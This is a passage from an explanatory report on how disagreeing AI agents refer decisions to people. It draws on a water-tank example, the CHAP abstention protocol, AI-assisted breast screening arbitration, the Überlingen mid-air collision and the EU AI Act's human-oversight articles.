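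In the tank example, the rules put the steps in a sensible order. A and B first disagree because one has a positive sample and the other a negative one, so they should seek context by sharing their readings. Agents with priors of 50% and 10% still disagree after reasoning in the same way from the same readings, so they should then refer the case to people. But the last rule would have them refer it even if one more reading could settle the matter in time. Wawer and Chudziak designed that rule for value judgements, which no reading can settle. Agents that disagree about a fact should first check whether a test is available.

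The test used five agents, all copies of one language model, each instructed to take a different perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The agents decided whether to keep or remove items from a collection of possible hate speech. People disagreed 0.80 standard deviations more about the items that divided the agents, which supports treating the agents' disagreement as a warning.

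The finer distinctions have weaker support. The figures for seeking context and for referral are close, at 0.751 and 0.782. People also disagreed far more when the agents agreed for similar reasons than when they agreed for different ones, although the system accepts the decision in both cases. That comparison covers only 24 items, but it fits the earlier evidence that copies of one model share errors.

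Wawer and Chudziak did not test whether following the rules leads to better decisions. They measured how similar reasons were by comparing numerical representations of the text, a method they call a coarse proxy. "The sample tested positive" and "the sample tested negative" could easily count as similar under this method, so A and B should compare their listed premises instead.

### Who answers, and what happens meanwhile

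Liang and colleagues propose a registry with a card for each person, listing their role, expertise, availability and contact details. An agent searches it for a suitable person who is free. In a simulated case, an agent repairing an online service used the registry to find an engineer, asked which of two files to change, and waited for permission before restarting the service. The simulation shows that the messages can work in one scenario, but it doesn't measure how often the agent would ask the right person or get a better decision.

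For the tank, the registry should list only people with the authority to decide, such as the duty engineer and a deputy.

Before taking a risky action, an agent following *A2H* waits for a person to allow or forbid it. Waiting is sensible when the action is deleting a database, but at the tank it leaves the valve in whatever position it is already in. The operator needs to choose an interim action that people can reverse and that does little harm whichever agent is right.

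*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) lets an agent decline a decision by declaring that it is abstaining and giving a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or the limit of its authority. A coordinating program records the abstention and refers the case to the appropriate person or group. Without the declaration, an operator might not be able to tell whether the agent has judged that it should not decide or has crashed. Frequent abstentions may also reveal missing tools or unclear policies.

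CHAP has a separate procedure for short questions during a task. The agent offers a fixed set of answers, sets a time limit and states what it will do if nobody replies in time. A referral from the tank should also include a default action, since the duty engineer may be unreachable.

CHAP is a working draft. Its two software versions pass the same tests of compliance with the specification, but Shahid and colleagues leave studying its use in practice to future work. They also acknowledge that the protocol cannot stop a person from approving something without reading it.

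### What the people receive

In BoardroomAI, the decision packet referred to people contains a recommendation, the alternatives, the constraints, the sources and assumptions, the remaining objections, the uncertainty, a log of changes, and the conditions for reopening the decision. A minority report describes the evidence that would change the dissenters' recommendation.

A packet can be too short for its recipient to make a decision. In one of Manivannan's experiments, which used 12 invented business cases, something changed after the agents had made a plan. The software correctly identified the affected parts every time and sent them, with some background, to the agent responsible for the new recommendation. In six cases that agent declined to choose because the packet left out some of the unchanged requirements or criteria. Manivannan has since proposed a fuller packet but has not tested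 it. No people took part in the experiment, but a duty engineer who receives only the disputed facts could have the same difficulty.

In an example referral for the tank, the agents took their samples at 09:00 and had results by 10:00, when the town switched to a reserve tank under the operator's standing instructions. The sampling pump then failed, so the agents could not take another sample.

| Referral sent at 11:05 | To the duty engineer, with a copy to the deputy |
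|---|---|
| Disputed claim | At 09:00 the tank contained harmful bacteria above the legal limit. |
| Shared evidence | A's sample tested positive (likelihood ratio 9). B's sample tested negative (likelihood ratio 1/4). Both agents accept both ratios. |
| Crux | The priors. A started at 50% and B at 10%. Two engineers chose these values and left no record of their reasons. |
| Credences | A: 69%. B: 20%. The action threshold is 50%, so A would close the tank and B would use it. |
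| Self-tests | Each agent tested ten contaminated and ten sterile bottles. A made one error on each set and B made two, as their stated error rates predict. |
| Agents consulted | C has no sample from today. D agrees with A, but is a copy of A and examined the same sample, so its answer adds no evidence. |
| What could settle it | One more sample run through A's test. If it is positive, both agents will close the tank; if negative, both will use it. The test takes an hour, and somebody would have to collect the sample by hand before 11:40. |
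| Options | Close the tank, use it, or use it and tell residents to boil their water. |
| Deadline | 12:45. The reserve runs out at 13:00. |
| Safe interim action | The disputed tank stays shut while the reserve supplies the town. |
| If nobody answers | The tank stays shut after 12:45, under a rule that the operator approved in advance. |

The engineer can see from the crux that there is no need to inspect two sensors that have just passed their tests. The row on what could settle the dispute may be the most useful, because a person can climb up and fill a bottle and the agents cannot.

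The message presents the evidence before the credences so that the engineer can form a view before seeing the agents' conclusions. It also gives both agents' positions, and Rahman and colleagues' results support doing so.

### Arbitration in breast screening

In the British national breast screening programme, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall.

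*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested how arbitration changes when an AI system replaces the second reader. The study used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. One arm combined the original decisions of two human readers, and the other combined the first reader's decision with that of a Google system. Pairs of specialists, drawn from a group of 22, then arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to them.

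| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Initial readings by people | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Cases sent to arbitration | 3,449 (7.6%) | 5,283 (11.6%) |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.6 | 7.8 |

The differences in recalls and cancers found were not statistically significant. The AI halved the work of initial reading but increased arbitration by about 50%. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the referral rate rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. Warren and colleagues still estimate a 40% saving in reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. An operator that replaces one monitor with a different kind should likewise expect the number of referrals to change, and should check that enough people are available to handle them.

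The researchers checked the arbiters' decisions against cancer diagnoses over the next 39 months. Before arbitration, the human reader or the AI had flagged 65.4% of the 723 women with cancer, but the arbiters recalled only 49.2%. Arbitration therefore dismissed correct flags for 117 women with cancer, but it also spared about 3,900 women without cancer an unnecessary recall. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed cancer does compared with an unnecessary recall, as with the two errors in the tank example.

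In 93 cases, the arbiters overruled a correct recall by the AI. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 caused symptoms before the next screening, and the next screening found 52. Much of the AI's potential advantage was in flagging cancers that were not found until later. Before arbitration, the arm with AI flagged about a third of these later cancers, compared with 13–15% in the human arm. After arbitration, the share still flagged was 8–9% in the arm with AI and about 6% in the human arm.

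Some of these decisions were reasonable. For 84 of the 93 women, the researchers could compare the area marked by the AI with the cancer's actual location. In 36 cases the AI had marked the wrong place, so it was right to recommend recall but for the wrong reason. In 24 it had marked only the cancer, and the arbiters still overruled it. The arbiters were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrated cases in that arm. Warren and colleagues think that a better system with clearer explanations could help find cancers earlier. The arbiters knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, so they may have judged differently than they would in a clinic.

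Arbitration cannot correct a mistake that both readers make. Neither the human reader nor the AI had flagged 250 of the 723 women with cancer, so no disagreement arose over them. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* similarly reports 40 cancers that two human readers detected but a reader paired with AI missed. In that study, the pairing detected more cancers overall but increased arbitration readings by 60.3%.

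### When there is no time to refer

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft crews had less than a minute to act, whereas arbiters can take a few minutes over a mammogram. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, both under the control of a centre in Zurich. Each carried a collision-avoidance system, which detects nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend. When two such systems detect a conflict, they normally give complementary instructions. The table follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, with times in UTC.

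| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | The system warns of traffic. | The system warns of traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the crew to descend. | |
| 21:34:56 | The crew starts to descend. The system instructs it to climb. | The system instructs the crew to descend, and the pilot obeys. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction. | |
| 21:35:10 | | The system instructs the crew to descend faster. |
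| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports its descent to the controller, who does not notice. |
| 21:35:24 | The system instructs the crew to climb faster. | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide. | The aircraft collide. |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out the system's instruction to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The crew had no clear rule to apply. Their operations manual gave the controller the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU found the international and national rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

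A fixed order of authority would have prevented the collision only if it put the systems above the controller. Under that rule, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. Under a rule that put the controller first, both would have descended, the Tupolev on the controller's instruction and the Boeing on its system's, because the controller had given the Boeing's crew no conflicting instruction. The systems also had better information, since their instructions were coordinated, while the controller could not see the instructions they had given either crew.

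In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots follow the system's instructions even when a controller told them otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on a commercial aviation site, dates the resulting change in international rules to November 2003. The right solution here was to give the machine priority over the controller, though pilots still carry out the manoeuvre.

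A controller in Karlsruhe also received an automatic warning of the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through because the main telephone system was down for maintenance and the backup had a fault. The Zurich controller was working at two stations while his colleague rested. Sending a referral is therefore not enough. The agents at the tank also need an acknowledgement, a second person to contact if they don't get one, and a default action if nobody responds.

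A water plant can also have conflicts this fast. Suppose an automatic cut-off closes a valve to prevent a pipe from bursting while another agent orders the valve to open. If the pipe could burst in ten seconds, the operator needs to have already decided which command prevails and tested that rule.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

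- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must give this task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act lists safety components in the water supply as high-risk, so A and B would probably qualify if they control a valve that protects the public. Article 14 sets no procedure for two systems that disagree, but an engineer can hardly interpret their outputs correctly without knowing that they conflict. The requirement for a safe state is another reason for the operator to define the interim action in advance.

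The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. The user may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

Under the law, if the two people disagree, the match remains unconfirmed and the user may not act on it. Requiring both to confirm reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose each person confirms 90% of correct matches and 10% of false ones, and they err independently. Together they confirm 81% of correct matches and 1% of false ones. Shared errors, such as a common tendency to trust the machine, would weaken the second check.

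None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, which include biometric identification and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.
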